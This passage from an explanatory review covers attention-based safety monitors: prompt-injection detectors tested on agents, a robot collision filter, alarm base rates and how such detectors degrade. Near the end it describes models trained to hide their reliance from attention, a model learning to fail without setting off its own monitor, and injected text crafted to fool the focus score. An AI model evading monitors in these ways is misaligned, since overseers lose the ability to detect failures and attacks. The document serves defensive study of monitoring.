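To select the heads, Hung and colleagues took 30 random sentences and added a simple attack to each. A head qualifies if its average weight on the instruction without the attack, minus four standard deviations, is higher than its average with the attack, plus four standard deviations. For example, a head with averages of 0.6 and 0.1 and standard deviations of 0.05 would qualify, because 0.4 is more than 0.3. Only 0.3% of the heads in Llama 3 8B qualified. On one dataset, these heads gave an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.821 for all heads together. The detector scored between 0.97 and 1.00 across five models and two collections of prompts, and Hung and colleagues concluded that the selected heads work across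 datasets.

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested the method on agents, which read the output of tools as they work. They also built a successor, AttnDA, which uses every head's share of attention on the instruction, relative to the instruction and the data together. Apart from a small correction, each head's share gets the coefficient

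$$w_h=\frac{\mu_h^{\text{attack}}-\mu_h^{\text{clean}}}{v_h^{\text{attack}}+v_h^{\text{clean}}},$$

where $\mu$ is the share's mean and $v$ its variance. A head counts for more if its attention changes strongly and consistently, in either direction. The table gives average AUROC over the five models that Hung and colleagues had used.

| Test data | Attention Tracker, simple attacks | AttnDA, simple attacks | Attention Tracker, same kind of data | AttnDA, same kind of data |
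|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short prompts) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool use) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (tasks with several steps) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

(The column headings show what data the researchers used to select or weight the heads.)

On AgentDojo, Attention Tracker was barely better than chance. AgentDojo's tool outputs are much longer than the prompts in deepset, and in Llama 3 the focus scores of clean and attacked inputs largely overlapped. In Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of the heads attended relatively more to the instruction during an attack. This contradicts the assumption behind Attention Tracker, whose selection rule discards such heads. AttnDA can use them, but it reached 0.94 only when Kawasaki and Lee trained it on AgentDojo itself. When they trained it on any of the other three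 datasets, it scored between 0.62 and 0.65.

The AgentDojo results come from only 51 samples, and the 95% interval around 0.94 runs from about 0.84 to 1.00. Even so, the gap between short prompts and agent tasks is large enough to matter. Protecting an agent with such a detector requires examples from that agent's own tasks.

### A safety filter that reads a robot's target

A robot arm picking up a cup has to touch the cup and nothing else, so a collision filter must know which object is the target. Earlier filters identified the obstacles with a vision-language model that was too slow to run more than once, at the start of a task. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, instead read the target from the robot policy's own attention at every step. Their filter runs alongside π0.5 without changing it:

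1. An image model finds the movable objects, and the filter fits an ellipsoid around each one. At later steps it updates only their positions.
2. One attention head, the third in layer 12, provides a map of how strongly the positions that produce the actions attend to each part of the image.
3. The filter adds up the attention on each object over several frames and divides it by the object's area in the image.
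4. The object with the highest result becomes the target if its lead is large enough, and all others count as obstacles. If the lead is too small, every object counts as an obstacle.
5. A constraint based on a control barrier function changes the planned movement as little as possible to keep the gripper away from the obstacles. If no movement satisfies the constraint, the arm stops.

Dividing each object's attention by its area keeps large objects from ranking highest through size alone. If a box covers 1,000 pixels and gets 0.10 of the attention, while a cup covers 300 pixels and gets 0.06, the cup ranks higher, with 0.0002 per pixel compared with 0.0001.

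Park and colleagues used four trial runs to choose the head that attended most to whatever the arm was supposed to approach. They then tested the filter in simulation, with 50 runs per task. The comparison filter received the exact position of one obstacle at the start and never updated it.

| Obstacle | Filter | Runs with a collision | Task completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
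| Still, near the target | None | 88% | 55% | 12% |
| | Fixed at the start | 18% | 73% | 63% |
| | Attention | 24% | 68% | 60% |
| Still, in the arm's path | None | 77% | 58% | 20% |
| | Fixed at the start | 24% | 68% | 56% |
| | Attention | 31% | 71% | 54% |
| Moving | None | 76% | 69% | 21% |
| | Fixed at the start | 71% | 64% | 26% |
| | Attention | 27% | 69% | 56% |

(Each figure is an average over four groups of tasks.)

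The attention filter clearly did better with moving obstacles, but attention may not be the reason. The attention filter also updated the position of every object at each step, which the comparison filter did not. Separating the two effects would require a filter that tracks every object but gets the target from the simulator. With still obstacles, the attention filter had slightly more collisions than the fixed one.

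Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds, because the filter recomputes only the one map it needs. The whole filter takes 49 milliseconds per step, mostly to find and locate objects, and the robot needs a command every 50 milliseconds. The policy takes about 30 milliseconds per step, so the system can keep up only if the filter and the policy run at the same time.

If the filter picks the wrong target, it makes two errors. Suppose the arm is reaching for a cup but the attention map is strongest on a vase beside it. The filter then removes the vase from its list of obstacles, so the gripper may hit it, and treats the cup as an obstacle, so the gripper can't grasp it. An unclear map is safer but blocks the arm from its target until the map becomes clear. Park and colleagues do not report how often the filter picks the wrong target. They attribute the remaining collisions to other limits,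 such as errors in locating objects and a filter that protects only the gripper, so the elbow can still hit something.

The filter can also allow a dangerous action when attention correctly identifies the policy's target. If the policy wrongly decides to grab the vase, its attention will presumably be on the vase, and the filter will allow the contact. The filter can prevent accidental collisions on the way to a target, but it doesn't check whether the target is the right one.

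The same head also predicted whether a task would succeed. In 80 runs, 36 of which failed, the amount of attention on the correct object early in the run separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.93. But this measure requires specifying the correct object in advance. A monitor can measure how concentrated the attention is without that information, but this gave a lower AUROC of 0.76.

### How often an alarm is right

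Nearly half of those 80 runs failed, whereas a system in regular use should fail rarely. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 fails, and a detector catches 95% of failures while raising a false alarm in 1% of successful runs. Out of 100,000 runs, we would expect:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Successful runs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

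Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are right, or about 9%. In general, if $p$ is the share of runs that fail, $s$ the share of failures the detector catches and $f$ the share of successful runs with a false alarm, then

$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+f\,(1-p)}.$$

With the same detector, 91% of alarms would be correct if 1 run in 10 failed. If the failure rate stayed at 1 in 1,000 but the false alarm rate fell to 0.1%, about 49% of alarms would be correct.

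Whether 9% precision is acceptable depends on what an alarm does. If it triggers a second, more demanding check, the detector is very useful, because it narrows the search to 1.1% of runs while keeping 95% of the failures. If it stops a robot in the middle of a task, it will cause more than ten needless stops for every justified one.

Test data can hide this problem because failures are usually common in it. About half of the summaries that Chuang and colleagues used contained errors. AUROC doesn't reveal it either, because it doesn't depend on how common failures are. It also covers every threshold, including ones that produce far too many false alarms.

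It also matters whether the 1% false-alarm rate applies to a whole run or to each decision. If a robot makes 300 decisions in a run, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, 95% of successful runs would have at least one. Consecutive camera frames are similar, so the errors would not be independent and the real figure would be lower, but still far above 1%.

### Alarms from other sources

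A system that uses attention can base its alarms on something other than the attention weights. In *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026) trained a Transformer to predict the course of severe reactor accidents, as a faster substitute for a simulation program. They use its attention weights for interpretation, but to decide whether to trust a prediction, they measure how far the predicted course lies from the training data, relative to how much those data normally vary.

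This distance ranked failed predictions above acceptable ones with an AUROC of 0.895. At the chosen threshold, the screen accepted about 37% of scenarios, none of which failed, and sent the rest to the full simulation. Only 3.8% of all predictions failed, so roughly 6% of those it rejected were bad. That many false alarms is reasonable when each one only adds computing time.

*Perceptual Attention-based Predictive Control* (Lee, Zakharov and colleagues, 2019) uses attention to support an alarm for unfamiliar situations in a model car. "Attention" here means selecting image regions along the car's expected path. The farthest region keeps its full resolution, so a distant obstacle fills more of the network's input. The network then computes its command 25 times with random parts switched off, and a wide spread of results serves as the alarm. Lee and colleagues report that this detected new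 obstacles earlier than previous methods.

When labelled examples are available, it may be simplest to train a network to output the alarm itself. Debbas, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Collision GAT*, trained a small attention network to score the collision risk of each robot's next step, using exact geometric calculations as labels. For robots moving freely in a plane, the network caught 99.96% of dangerous steps, and 91% of its warnings were correct. No collisions occurred in 100 simulated worlds of this kind, but 148 of 994 robots never reached their goals. The same calculations checked every executed step, so any collision the network missed would have been detected.

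### How a working signal stops working

Retraining can break a detector without visible signs. Park and colleagues' filter relies on one head in one version of π0.5, and the next version may use that head for something else. The filter would still compute a score for every object and might still pick a target, so developers need to select the heads again and repeat the test on labelled cases after every update.

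New conditions can have the same effect on an unchanged model, as happened when Attention Tracker was used on long tool outputs. It helps to record the range of input properties, such as length, in the original test and to flag any input outside that range. A sudden change in the share of runs that trigger an alarm is another reason to investigate, though it doesn't show whether the system or the detector has changed.

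Attention weights can also become misleading. Researchers have deliberately trained models whose attention hides the inputs they rely on. Something similar could happen by accident if developers penalised a model during training for setting off its own monitor, since the model could learn to fail without setting it off. An attacker who knows the focus score could also search for an injected text that leaves attention on the user's instruction. A second monitor that doesn't use attention can reveal such cases if its results start to differ from the first monitor's.

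Checking past runs for missed failures is inefficient. In the base-rate example, only 5 of the 98,906 runs without an alarm failed, or about 1 in 20,000, so a random sample would rarely contain one. Planting known failures, such as harmless test instructions in an agent's emails, is more practical. If the detector catches 95 of 100 planted failures, its true detection rate for failures of that kind is probably between 89% and 98%. But the planted failures must resemble real ones. Attention Tracker would have passed a test with short prompts and then missed many attacks on agents.

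### What people gain from seeing attention maps

Some designers display a model's attention to people instead of feeding it to a detector. In *AEGIS*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded where 20 people looked while driving in virtual reality, trained a model to predict their gaze, and used its predictions to guide a driving agent's attention. In a survey of 80 people, respondents found the agent's attention and decisions easier to understand than those of existing approaches.

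This is evidence that the maps are plausible, as one would expect after training the agent to look where people look. It doesn't show that the maps are faithful, and the training may even make them less useful as a warning. If the agent has learned to attend to pedestrians because people do, its map may highlight a pedestrian whether or not the car will brake.

A more useful test would measure whether people predict the agent's behaviour better when they see its attention map. The *AEGIS* agent controls only the accelerator and brake, so an experimenter could pause a recording and ask whether the car will brake in the next second. Half the participants would see the map. If people were right 70% of the time without the map and 80% with it, about 290 independent predictions per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The recordings should include runs in which the car fails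 to brake. A map that also made viewers more confident in those runs would be harmful to someone supervising the car, even if it improved their predictions on average.
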